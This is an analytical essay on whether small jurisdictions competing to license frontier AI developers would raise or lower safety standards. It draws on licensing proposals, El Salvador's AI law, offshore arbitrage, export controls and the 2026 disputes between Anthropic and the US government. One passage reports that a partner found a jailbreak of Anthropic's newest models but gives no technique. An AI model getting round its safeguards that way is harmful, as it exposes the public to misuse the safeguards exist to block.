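# Would small jurisdictions competing to license frontier AI developers raise or lower safety standards?

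## What would it mean for a small jurisdiction to license a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and there are few others. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. A licence is a public authority's permission to operate, which comes with conditions and can be withdrawn. Banks, airlines and casinos need one. People have argued for several years about whether frontier developers should too, mostly in the context of large countries licensing the companies that sell in their own markets.

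Small jurisdictions might also license frontier AI developers. A small jurisdiction is a state or self-governing territory, such as Gibraltar or Bermuda, whose own market is too small to matter to the company it licenses. It therefore competes on its rules, fees and reputation. The licensor is the jurisdiction, or its authority, that grants the licence and supervises the company holding it. Shipowners, online casinos and crypto exchanges have shopped among small licensors for years. If AI developers did the same, safety standards could rise or fall. In a race to the bottom, each licensor loosens its rules or enforcement to win licensees, and all of them end up with lower standards than they would choose together. In a race to the top, licensees seek the stricter licence because it is worth more to them than it costs.

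### How the licence would work

Suppose Gibraltar, Bermuda and a few other places each offer licences to AI developers, and a developer chooses one and applies. To regulate the work that might do harm, the licensor has to bind the company that controls training and release. A developer could instead set up a subsidiary in Gibraltar to hold the licence while the parent company goes on training models in California. A licensor that accepted this arrangement would supervise only the subsidiary's office.

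The licensor judges the applicant on three criteria: track record, standards and local presence. Track record covers what went wrong with the applicant's earlier models, how quickly it disclosed it, and whether it kept its published safety promises. Standards are the safety rules the applicant must follow once licensed. They might include those described in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), such as protecting the model against theft, testing for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and monitoring the model once customers are using it. Local presence means having real staff, spending, assets and decision-making in the jurisdiction. Lawyers call this economic substance, to distinguish it from a registered address.

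In return, the developer might want legal certainty. In July 2026 Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* described the American government as improvising its controls on access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A written rulebook and a single named supervisor look attractive by comparison, although the rules would bind only the government that wrote them. A licence could also carry protection from lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that opt in, and that those developers gain protection from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over their customers' misuse of the models. A licence might also improve a company's reputation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a new body to test frontier models,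 and called the frontier designation a "prestige kind of asset", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

Market access would probably be worth more than any of these, and no small jurisdiction can grant much of it alone. It depends on recognition, meaning that another state, an insurer or a buyer accepts the licence as sufficient evidence of safety or as permission to enter its market. The recognition threshold is the lowest standard at which others still recognise a licence. The broadest form of recognition is a passport, which lets a firm licensed in one member of a common market sell throughout that market. Under a point-of-consumption rule, a firm must satisfy the law of the place where its customers are, so the small jurisdiction's licence gives it no access to markets elsewhere. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University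 in March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala called on governments to recognise one another's core AI safety standards, and on developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test their models. That is still a proposal, and large markets such as the European Union have their own AI laws.

The licensor earns application and annual fees, and gains some jobs if it enforces the presence requirement. It may also gain influence, since a territory that supervises a company like Anthropic has some claim to be heard when larger states negotiate AI rules. The fees affect how carefully the licensor behaves, because it would lose future fees if its licence lost credibility. The present value of those fees is the licence's franchise value. A licensor with many paying licensees has much more franchise value to protect than a new licensor, which has hardly any.

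Withdrawing a licence would presumably follow the usual course: notice of a breach, a deadline to fix it, suspension, then revocation with a right of appeal. A bank that loses its only licence has to stop taking deposits, but a developer that lost its Gibraltar licence would still have its models, chips, staff in California and, unless other countries reacted, customers. It would lose the mark, any protection from lawsuits and any recognition that depended on the licence, so the strength of the threat depends on how valuable those benefits are. Revocation would also hurt the licensor, because there are so few frontier developers that a small jurisdiction might license only one or two.

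### How it differs from incorporation, certification and model approval

A company can have other legal ties to a small jurisdiction that resemble a license but don't require anyone to examine an AI model. Incorporation creates the company and determines which law governs its shareholders and directors. Tax residence determines who taxes its profits.

An ordinary business licence in a free zone (a district with its own company rules and tax terms) does not either, even when it has "AI" in its name. The United Arab Emirates has several of these. The Dubai International Financial Centre launched one in 2022, and Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Launches Ground Breaking Artificial Intelligence* advertised a place in the centre's Innovation Hub and the chance of long-term visas for employees. The scheme is meant to attract AI companies and coders to relocate, according to the UAE Government's *Artificial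 Intelligence (AI) and coding licence*. The centre's current innovation licence costs around $1,500 a year, according to the law firm Paoletti (2026). In Abu Dhabi, the Masdar City free zone sells a licence with office space from about $3,268 a year, according to Middle East Briefing's *Abu Dhabi Provides Tax Incentives For AI Investors and Start Ups*. The emirate of Sharjah announced what it called the world's first commercial AI licence, with Microsoft as its partner. In Lillywhite's *Sharjah to launch first commercial AI licence in partnership with Microsoft*, the head of the emirate's foreign investment office explained the licence. Fees of this size could not pay for an examination of a frontier model.

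Certification applies to a product. Malta, for instance, has offered to certify individual AI systems, but a buyer can learn little from one system's certificate about how its maker handles the next system.

Approving individual models is closer to licensing a developer, and most current American proposals take that form. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit each new model for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the review before it could enter the American market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency, patterned on the one that regulates aviation, with the statutory power to block unsafe models.

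Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company rather than the model. A rule about models needs a test for which models it covers, usually the amount of computation used in training. California's bill SB 1047, which failed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, from the same year, almost certainly fell below that threshold but did better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. They also point out that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than its models. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. They think AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers,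 because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a sound product dangerous overnight, whereas a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

I find no claim in that argument about offshore licensing, and its reasoning makes a small licensor's job harder.

If safety depends on what the whole firm does from day to day, the licensor has to monitor all of it, including the majority that is outside the jurisdiction. Testing one model before release would be a smaller task, and inspectors could do much of it remotely.

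### The dispute over licensing AI at all

The general case for and against licences took shape in 2023 and early 2024. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that enforcing it would take ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres as training became cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million to train. They also argued that licences would concentrate the industry in a few firms and give those firms more influence over their regulators. Smith answered in January 2024 that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to leave to liability after the event, and that a licence could attach conditions to the computing cluster, to training and to release. Brookings'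 *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that a licence enriches incumbents, but that safety standards and a new agency to oversee them are worth having. The dispute remains unresolved. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026), Ball, whose certification scheme can look like a licence, rejected a licensing regime as too great a concentration of power. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* urged Congress to create a public licensing system before Anthropic sells shares to the public.

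These arguments don't all apply equally to small jurisdictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about enforcement concerns compulsory licences, whereas a developer would apply to Gibraltar voluntarily. Their worry about influence over regulators applies more strongly, because a developer could be worth more than the entire economy of the jurisdiction licensing it. Smith thought even the American government lacked the machine-learning expertise to run a licensing system, and a territory the size of a town would have much less.

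### The nearest existing schemes

As of October 2026, no small state, territory or free zone appears to license frontier AI developers on safety grounds or to have published a plan to do so, though a draft may have gone unnoticed. Bermuda is an obvious candidate, but its financial regulator proposed no licensing regime or pre-approval when it consulted in August 2026 on guidance for financial firms that use AI, according to Walkers' *BMA consults on AI guidance for Bermuda financial services sector* (2026). In Gibraltar the interest comes from lawyers. *Gibraltar and AI*, by the local law firm Hassans, presents the territory as a natural host for AI businesses because it previously made room for online gambling and crypto firms, but names no AI licence. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a template with three tiers of licence that any country could adopt. Its training licence would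 apply above 10^25 floating-point operations, and applicants would have to present a plan for reducing risk.

El Salvador comes closest. Its *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), a law to promote AI, created a national AI agency and a register of developers. Registered developers are not liable for other people's misuse of their tools if they follow the technical rules that apply to them and can show reasonable efforts to meet security and ethical standards. Ball proposed much the same trade for the United States. Another clause removes liability for the use of exported AI outside El Salvador if the exporter obeys Salvadoran export law and the relevant international agreements. Harm from that use is external harm, meaning harm from a licensee that falls on people outside the licensor's territory, and the Salvadoran legislature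 has little reason of its own to worry about it. Foreign courts would probably not feel bound by the clause, so its value to a large developer is doubtful.

The *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), the implementing rules of the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, require very little in exchange. Companies that only supply general-purpose models to others do not have to register, so a frontier developer would register for the legal protection. A foreign company can do so without setting up a local one if it names a representative. The agency checks that safety controls exist but does not review them in technical detail. It cannot demand source code, model weights or raw training data, or compel an outside audit of them. A company certified under an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation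 manages AI, is presumed to comply. If a company breaks the rules, the agency first provides guidance and at least sixty days to fix the problem, then issues a formal notice and an order. It refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities, and the listed steps do not include removal from the register. El Salvador therefore has few of the powers it would need as a licensor, although it offers much of what a licensee would want.

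### Offshore AI as a threat and as an opportunity

Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, predicted in *Offshore* (2023) an AI industry resembling offshore finance, in which companies spread themselves across borders until no single government can hold them to account. In his hypothetical example, a firm selling election disinformation has a holding company in Bermuda that runs an algorithm from Ireland, on data from a country with weak privacy law, in a rented data centre in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a company's legal location to fall under the rules it prefers. Nussbaum argues that AI shares the features that made finance hard to police. It moves as fast as a network connection allows, investigators struggle to find or seize it abroad, and they need help from governments that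 profit from the business. He adds that shipowners did the same with ships, which are huge and easy to track, so it should be easier still with software. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, explains why a host might cooperate. Companies can share the gains from arbitrage with a local jurisdiction and so induce it to keep regulation low.

But Nussbaum's example is a firm that wants to hide, and a developer that applies for a licence wants people to know about it. He conceded in 2023 that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and expected this to change as models became smaller and cheaper. He was half right at best. A given level of capability does get cheaper, as Narayanan and Kapoor stressed, but building frontier models has become more expensive, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion. His offshore archipelago seems more likely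 to attract firms some way behind those two.

Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, first published in July 2025, also compares AI companies to ships that sail under flags of convenience, but it welcomes the outcome Nussbaum fears. A flag of convenience is a ship's registration in a country other than its owner's, usually for lighter rules and taxes. Four registries (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong) account for more than half of the world's maritime freight capacity, while the American share has fallen from 50 per cent in the 1950s to 0.57 per cent. The article predicts that AI companies will leave in the same way if Washington tries to license them, and it names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as places ready to receive them. It argues that governments benefit from competition as businesses do, and gives the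 example of McDonald's serving its customers better because there is a Burger King across the street.

The hamburger comparison is weak because the person who chooses a hamburger also eats it, but when a badly run ship fouls a coast, or a badly guarded model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims had no say in where the owner registered. The shipping figures show that owners move when it is profitable, but not whether the ships became more or less safe. According to the article, the four countries mostly offer low tax, quick incorporation and public support for start-ups, none of which involves judging whether a developer is safe. Both writers also assume that an AI developer can change jurisdictions about as easily as a shipowner changes flags. Governments have courted Anthropic, but a company with data centres, thousands of staff and American chips is much harder to move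 than an entry in a shipping register.

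## Could a frontier developer move to where its licence was issued?

Small jurisdictions can compete for a developer only if it can choose between them, and that depends on which parts of its business have to move. A developer has staff and a legal seat, where it or its parent is registered. It trains models in data centres and serves them to customers over the internet. A shipowner who changes flag moves only the legal seat, but a licensing jurisdiction that wants to supervise training would need more of the business to move.

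### What holds each part in place

The legal seat is the easiest part of a company to place, especially when the company is new. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have registrations in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*, although their business is overwhelmingly Chinese. Changing the seat later is harder. Investors own shares in a particular company under a particular jurisdiction's law, and a stock exchange or its regulator may refuse a company because of where it is registered. Moving a Chinese start-up's registration back to China takes six to twelve months.

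American law does little to stop individual staff from moving abroad. But a company that relocated would have difficulty keeping its team together, since researchers who would rather stay in San Francisco could join a competitor there. China restricts its researchers' movement more. An executive at Bright Data, a web-scraping firm, told Fortune that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave the country without informing the government, so those firms open offices in Singapore and hire people there.

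Few places can supply enough chips and electricity for training, but law also affects where developers train. In its consultation on copyright and AI, the UK government said that leading developers train outside Britain because its copyright rules are unclear, choosing countries where the rules are clearer or more permissive. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so a developer that trains in America owes British authors nothing under British law. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, since the developers avoid British copyright rules while still serving British customers.

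It is less certain how much of this copyright explains, because America also has the chips and the money. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) credited American fair-use law with making its investment there possible, but OpenAI was asking Britain for a broad copyright exception at the time. The same document cites Singapore's copyright act as a model for such an exception. OpenAI has since opened an applied laboratory in Singapore, with engineers who help customers use its models, but a permissive rule is apparently not enough to attract training.

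Of a developer's activities, serving customers is the easiest to do across borders. It still depends on the laws of the countries where the customers live and on the developer's home government, which can block foreigners' access, as the American government did in June 2026.

### Could Washington stop a developer from leaving?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay Woodruff wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, argues that the president could block a company's departure without asking Congress and probably would. Woodruff considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether. It could not do so while renting American data centres from abroad, because the government could still act through the cloud provider. It would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, including the model weights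 (the numbers produced by training that make the model work).

The first obstacle to moving would be export controls on chips. Advanced AI chips fall under the US Export Administration Regulations, which the president can change by executive order. Taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, so a company would need permission to ship its own chips to its new data centre abroad.

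The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Even a company that left its chips behind would need to pay foreign landlords, banks and suppliers, and the government could block those payments. Breaking either law is a crime that can carry a prison sentence.

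Woodruff writes that smugglers tend to move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer trying to leave secretly would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. Banks, shippers and cloud providers that helped would be breaking the law themselves.

A company that abandoned its American assets and started again abroad would lose its data centres, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. It would struggle to buy new chips, because Washington can threaten foreign chipmakers with the loss of American equipment and software. It would also lose American investors and any bank that wants to do business in America, which includes nearly every large bank. Woodruff concludes that developers cannot credibly oppose regulation by threatening to relocate.

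I think most of this holds, but some of its premises are weaker than others.

The emergency powers require a threat from abroad, and a company that moves to Canada to operate under Canadian law is an odd example of one. Woodruff replies that the government has read this requirement broadly. A recent ruling against Trump's tariffs might suggest limits to that reading, but Woodruff argues that the case is different because tariffs are taxes, while freezing assets is an outright restriction. That may well be right, though no court has tested the distinction on a departing AI company.

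The essay also treats moving the weights abroad as illegal, though in February it was doubtful that export controls covered them. The June order, a letter from the Commerce Department restricting access to two named models, removed some of that doubt. The company complied the same day.

Woodruff predicts that the American government would have the political will to stop a developer from leaving. But the same administration has allowed chip sales to China, so it does not seem determined to keep AI at home. Woodruff answers that chip sales leave profits and jobs in America and can be stopped later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. Woodruff also found no good estimate of where each developer's computing is, and infers its location from the cloud companies' data centres and from building plans.

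Woodruff's argument is weakest against a developer that doesn't want to escape US jurisdiction. If Anthropic registered a subsidiary in Bermuda and kept everything else in California, Washington would lose nothing and have little reason to object. Woodruff expects a backlash even against gradual moves of staff and data centres, but offers less evidence for this than for the rest of the argument.

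### Why no ally could take a whole laboratory

In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), Leicht reached a similar conclusion by asking what a host would have to provide. He writes for governments allied with America and would like them to have more of the AI industry, but he thinks the idea of moving Anthropic to Europe rests on a mistake about what a frontier developer is. In his view, the company's position depends on the computing power it can get this year and next, whereas people tend to picture engineers who might prefer Paris.

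By his figures, Anthropic has about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at Project Rainier, a 2.2-gigawatt campus, plus capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre deal. The public supercomputers in the European Union's EuroHPC programme have about 57,000 accelerators, the chips that do AI calculations, in total. A planned one-gigawatt site in France had only reached a memorandum, and the EU's "AI gigafactories" would not operate before 2028.

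These numbers support his conclusion but not quite his wording. A million divided by 57,000 is about 17.5, so the gap in chip counts with this one site is a little more than one order of magnitude, not several as he writes. Anthropic's other contracts would widen it. The count is crude, because accelerators differ in speed and it leaves out private data centres in Europe. The power figure works out at 2.2 kilowatts per chip, which seems high even with cooling, so it probably describes the fully built campus and not just the first million chips. None of this makes the European bid workable, because a developer that fell behind by a factor of five for two years would probably no longer be at the frontier.

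The other obstacle Leicht sees is raising capital. Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. A move would force it to reassure investors again and perhaps to list on an exchange where less money is available. He adds that a public invitation to move would not help Anthropic bargain with the administration, which knows the company cannot leave. Anthropic would instead have to refuse loudly to avoid looking disloyal.

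Leicht proposes instead that allied countries try to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business over time. They could offer long government contracts, money from pension and sovereign wealth funds, energy for data centres and lower taxes. He also wants them to relax copyright and data-protection rules, so that developers can train models there at least as freely as in America. Under this plan, even a coalition of rich democracies would compete partly by loosening its rules, though Leicht does not propose weakening rules about dangerous capabilities.

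Expanding abroad gradually seems much more plausible than moving outright. It doesn't force a developer to choose between governments, and Washington could treat it as foreigners buying American products. But a jurisdiction needs capital, talent and infrastructure to attract that expansion, and small ones mostly lack them. Leicht thinks even the EU has too little of them to do so alone, and suggests that it work with Canada and Britain.

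### The courtship of Anthropic in 2026

Both essays were prompted by a dispute that began in late February, when Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, demanded that Anthropic remove contract clauses forbidding the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei refused. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American firm had received before, and Trump told government agencies to stop using its services, according to DW's *AI* (2026). Anthropic went to court. The dispute gave it at least as strong a reason to leave the United States as any other frontier developer had.

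In March Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesman of Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to Chancellor Merz and to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. He suggested offering Anthropic a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, a group of European investors that would include pension funds, and a guarantee that European governments would work with it. He told DW that success was unlikely and that he wanted to start a discussion. Daniel Abbou, who heads the German AI industry association, called it a "very, very nice idea" but thought it unrealistic. He pointed out that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's main investors and that a move might endanger its contracts and its cash. He preferred a joint laboratory in Europe.

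Britain's proposals were more modest. *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (Shah, 2026) reported in April that they ranged from a larger London office to a dual stock listing. Officials planned to put them to Amodei when he visited in late May. A developer can accept a bigger office without offending Washington, and a second listing would let it raise money in London while staying American. By then a judge had temporarily blocked the supply-chain designation, which also made leaving less urgent.

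The June dispute instead arose from an export control directive that Anthropic received on the 12th. The directive required the company to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

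The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that make Fable suitable for public use. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, identified Amazon as the partner that found it. Anthropic replied that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also objected that the order did not follow the transparent statutory process Anthropic wants for blocking unsafe models.

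In response, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU with "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company". He didn't say whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or something looser, as The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) noted. The Commission had not publicly answered by 29 June, the day before the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

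The terms of the settlement resemble the conditions of a licence. In a letter that Reuters saw, the commerce secretary wrote that the models no longer required an export licence. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The US government obtained these terms in under three weeks without a licensing statute, because it controlled something the developer needed.

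Anthropic did not move its headquarters or its main computing that year, despite severe pressure from its own government and invitations from several rich countries. The April report on the British offer came too early to show whether the offer would lead the London office to grow.

A licence from a small jurisdiction would not have exempted Anthropic from the Commerce Department's order in June. Even if Gibraltar had licensed the company, its weights and most of its staff would still have been within the department's reach. Anthropic also could not have let a Gibraltarian inspector test either model while the order stood, because the inspector would have been a foreign national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. A small licensor would have to plan for another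 such order.

### Singapore and the Cayman Islands

Small jurisdictions have nonetheless attracted some AI business, Singapore most of all. OpenAI opened a regional office there in 2024. In May 2026 it committed 300 million Singapore dollars, about $234 million, and announced its first applied laboratory outside the United States. Google DeepMind also has one there. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that Anthropic has advertised jobs in finance, product support and economic research, and that Tencent has increased its investment. Companies praise the country's stability, its universities and its access to Asian customers.

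This suggests that a small state can attract offices by being well governed. By the companies' own account, Singapore did not have to offer lax AI rules to get them. But the jobs there are mostly in selling and adapting models trained elsewhere. A supervisor in Singapore could examine how OpenAI's local engineers install a model in a bank, but would learn much less about how OpenAI trained it.

The case of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins, also shows that moving a company's legal seat may not free it from its former regulators. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, partly to avoid Western regulatory scrutiny and reach foreign capital. In December it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing moved to block the sale and in April 2026 ordered the companies to unwind it, claiming jurisdiction because Manus still had operations in China. Sebastian Wiendieck,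 a lawyer who practises in China, said regulators had looked "straight through the Singapore holding structure".

A larger share of the AI industry is registered in the Cayman Islands. Many Chinese technology firms use a red-chip structure, in which a company registered abroad owns the Chinese business. This structure makes foreign investment easier. About a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings that China approved in 2025 involved offshore holdings, and most of those were red chips.

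In 2026 the Chinese securities regulator told some red-chip companies to unwind their offshore structures before they could list. StepFun, a Shanghai developer of general-purpose models with a Cayman holding company and substantial state funding, decided to comply, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was still considering whether it had to comply. By May it had told investors that it would dismantle its structure too, according to Teleborsa's *Moonshot AI prepara l'IPO a Hong Kong* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. A joint venture would let foreign investors keep their stakes. In June, Li (2026) reported in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that the pressure was reaching more companies. In November, Seyfferth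 (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* that Moonshot was dissolving its Cayman company ahead of its Hong Kong listing.

The Cayman case is a warning for would-be licensors. Unlike Gibraltar or Bermuda, the islands had real model developers on their register, but they attracted them with convenient company law, which gave the islands no power to inspect models. When Beijing wanted the companies back, it only had to make a stock-market listing conditional on their return, and the islands had no comparable incentive to offer them to stay.

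### The threat to leave

AI companies have nevertheless warned for years that bad policy will drive them abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of these warnings. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if regulation became too heavy. In 2025 OpenAI warned the American government that regulatory arbitrage would shift development to places with little oversight. Anthropic told the same officials that developers might have to move overseas, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them.

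The warnings were about different things. Anthropic feared that America would not build power supplies fast enough, which has little to do with safety rules. OpenAI threatened to stop selling to customers in Europe, but it still sells to them even though the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It told Britain in 2025 that talent and infrastructure would flow to countries that encourage AI development, and that restrictive copyright rules would make it difficult to expand its small British research team. A threat to expand elsewhere is more credible than a threat to leave, because a company can carry it out simply by hiring in another country.

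Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the assumption they all share, that oversight slows companies down enough to make them flee. He draws on the work of Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who attributes Europe's technological lag mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. These problems would keep developers away even if Europe repealed its digital rules. He also disputes the claim that China is unregulated and ready to benefit. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment.

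Abiri thinks some rules even attract business. Firms that tested new products under supervision in the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15 per cent more funding and were 50 per cent more likely to raise capital at all. After Congress gave the American drug regulator more money and fixed deadlines, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri concedes that bad regulation can be costly, and cites the compliance burden that the Dodd-Frank Act placed on small American banks.

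This reply is persuasive against the claim that any regulation drives companies out, but it doesn't show that developers ignore regulation when they choose a location. Most of the evidence concerns investment and innovation, not location, and it comes from financial start-ups, carmakers and drug companies. The British copyright example suggests that rules can affect location, since the government itself believed that its rules had kept AI training out of the country. Regulation probably has some influence on where developers put their next office or data centre, but hardly any on where they keep the company.

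A small licensor's whole market is business that can easily move elsewhere. If Woodruff is right, a tech lobbyist in Washington who threatens that a developer will leave is mostly bluffing. The same threat would be serious in Gibraltar, where the developer has only a subsidiary and an office to move.

### What a small jurisdiction could compete for

A developer could cheaply register a subsidiary in the licensing jurisdiction, open a sales or applied-research office there, and perhaps move a safety team of a few dozen people who could work in any pleasant city. New companies could also incorporate their parent company there before they have many investors or chips, as the Chinese start-ups did in the Cayman Islands. Moving an established developer's parent company is expensive and would attract its home government's attention.

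Most small jurisdictions could not host a frontier developer's computing. A gigawatt data-centre campus needs far more electricity than a territory like Gibraltar or Bermuda can supply. Small Gulf states have more energy and money, and companies are already building large data centres in the Middle East. But the American government controls the export of the chips, so the host shares authority over them with Washington.

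A licensor's hold over a licensee depends largely on what the licensee has in the territory. Leicht wants countries to host data centres so that they can switch them off if a developer breaks its promises. He suggests that a coalition with 10 per cent of the world's computing power for running models could do real harm to the rest of the world by taking that capacity offline. A jurisdiction with one small data centre could interrupt service only to some customers, and only until the developer routed them elsewhere.

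A licensor with no computing on its territory could still close the developer's local office, refuse work permits, end tax concessions, cancel government contracts, and withdraw the licence and the benefits that came with it. The local assets alone would give it little power. OpenAI's $234 million commitment to Singapore is among the largest that a frontier developer has made to a small state, but it is less than a quarter of one per cent of what OpenAI has raised. A developer would not change how it trains a model to protect that sum. It might do so to keep a licence that insurers or large markets required, but the licensor's power would then come from those insurers or markets.

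The licensor could ask for more local presence before granting the licence. Every senior employee or data centre that a developer moved to Gibraltar would make leaving more expensive and give the regulator more to inspect and more leverage over the developer. But the requirement would also give the developer a reason to apply to Bermuda instead, if Bermuda asked only for an office.

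## When does competition between licensors lower standards, and when does it raise them?

Whether this kind of undercutting leaves everyone with worse rules depends mainly on who is harmed when the rules are weak. Economists and lawyers have argued about this question since the 1950s, first over towns and later over company law and factory smoke.

### Towns, company charters and factories

People have a reason to hide how much they want a public service, because admitting it might raise their taxes. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that this problem matters less for services that towns provide, since families reveal what they want by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a town that spends on them, and a town that taxes heavily for bad schools loses residents.

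Tiebout made seven assumptions. Families can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them down. Each town has an ideal size, and towns below that size try to attract newcomers. Finally, no town's services help or harm its neighbours. Tiebout gave two examples where this last assumption fails: a town benefits if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers if its neighbour polices badly. He thought towns might have to combine some services where such effects are large.

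That is the assumption that fails worst for AI, because a developer that chooses a lax licensor passes most of the risk to outsiders.

Company law is a closer comparison, because a company can choose its law without moving. An American company can incorporate in any state, and most large ones choose Delaware. William Cary, a law professor, argued in 1974 that managers make the choice, so states compete to please managers at the shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital market. If the law lets managers take value from shareholders, the company's share price falls and it pays more to raise money, until it fails or a bidder buys it and replaces the managers. Winter concluded that managers who want to keep their jobs will choose law that suits shareholders, and that states will compete to supply it.

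*The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) points out that the two sides agreed about most things. Both assumed that companies look for the law they prefer and can switch cheaply, and that states want the revenue. They disagreed about whose preferences determine a company's choice. Romano mostly sides with Winter, and thinks company law has no significant effect on outsiders, since its costs and benefits fall on managers and shareholders wherever they live.

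Winter's argument applies to AI only where a lax licence hurts people who can respond by paying the developer less. Customers can leave after a leak, and investors who expect lawsuits can pay less for the developer's shares. But a hospital attacked using the model cannot withdraw its business if it was never a customer. It could sue, and the prospect of damages would then lower the developer's share price, much as Winter described. A licence that protects the developer from such suits, as El Salvador's register partly does, would remove that pressure.

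Some scholars doubt that American states compete for charters at all, because hardly any of them try to take business from Delaware. Romano answers that the other states compete defensively, by revising their own laws to keep local companies. She adds that the threat of a new competitor can discipline Delaware, so long as entering the market is cheap. In AI licensing, a lax licensor could enter much more cheaply than a strict one, because it needs only a statute and a small office, while a strict licensor needs people who can test frontier models, and they are scarce and expensive. The threat of entry would therefore probably do more to lower standards than to raise them.

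The race to the bottom is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, a form that comes from the argument about pollution. Each state does better by relaxing its rules to attract factories, whatever the other states do, but all of them would prefer strict rules everywhere to lax rules everywhere.

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, attacked this reasoning in 1992 and defended his attack against four critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). He thinks of a state as selling firms the right to locate there in exchange for paying its taxes and following its regulations. Competition between sellers usually benefits everyone, so people who fear competition between states have to explain why it is different.

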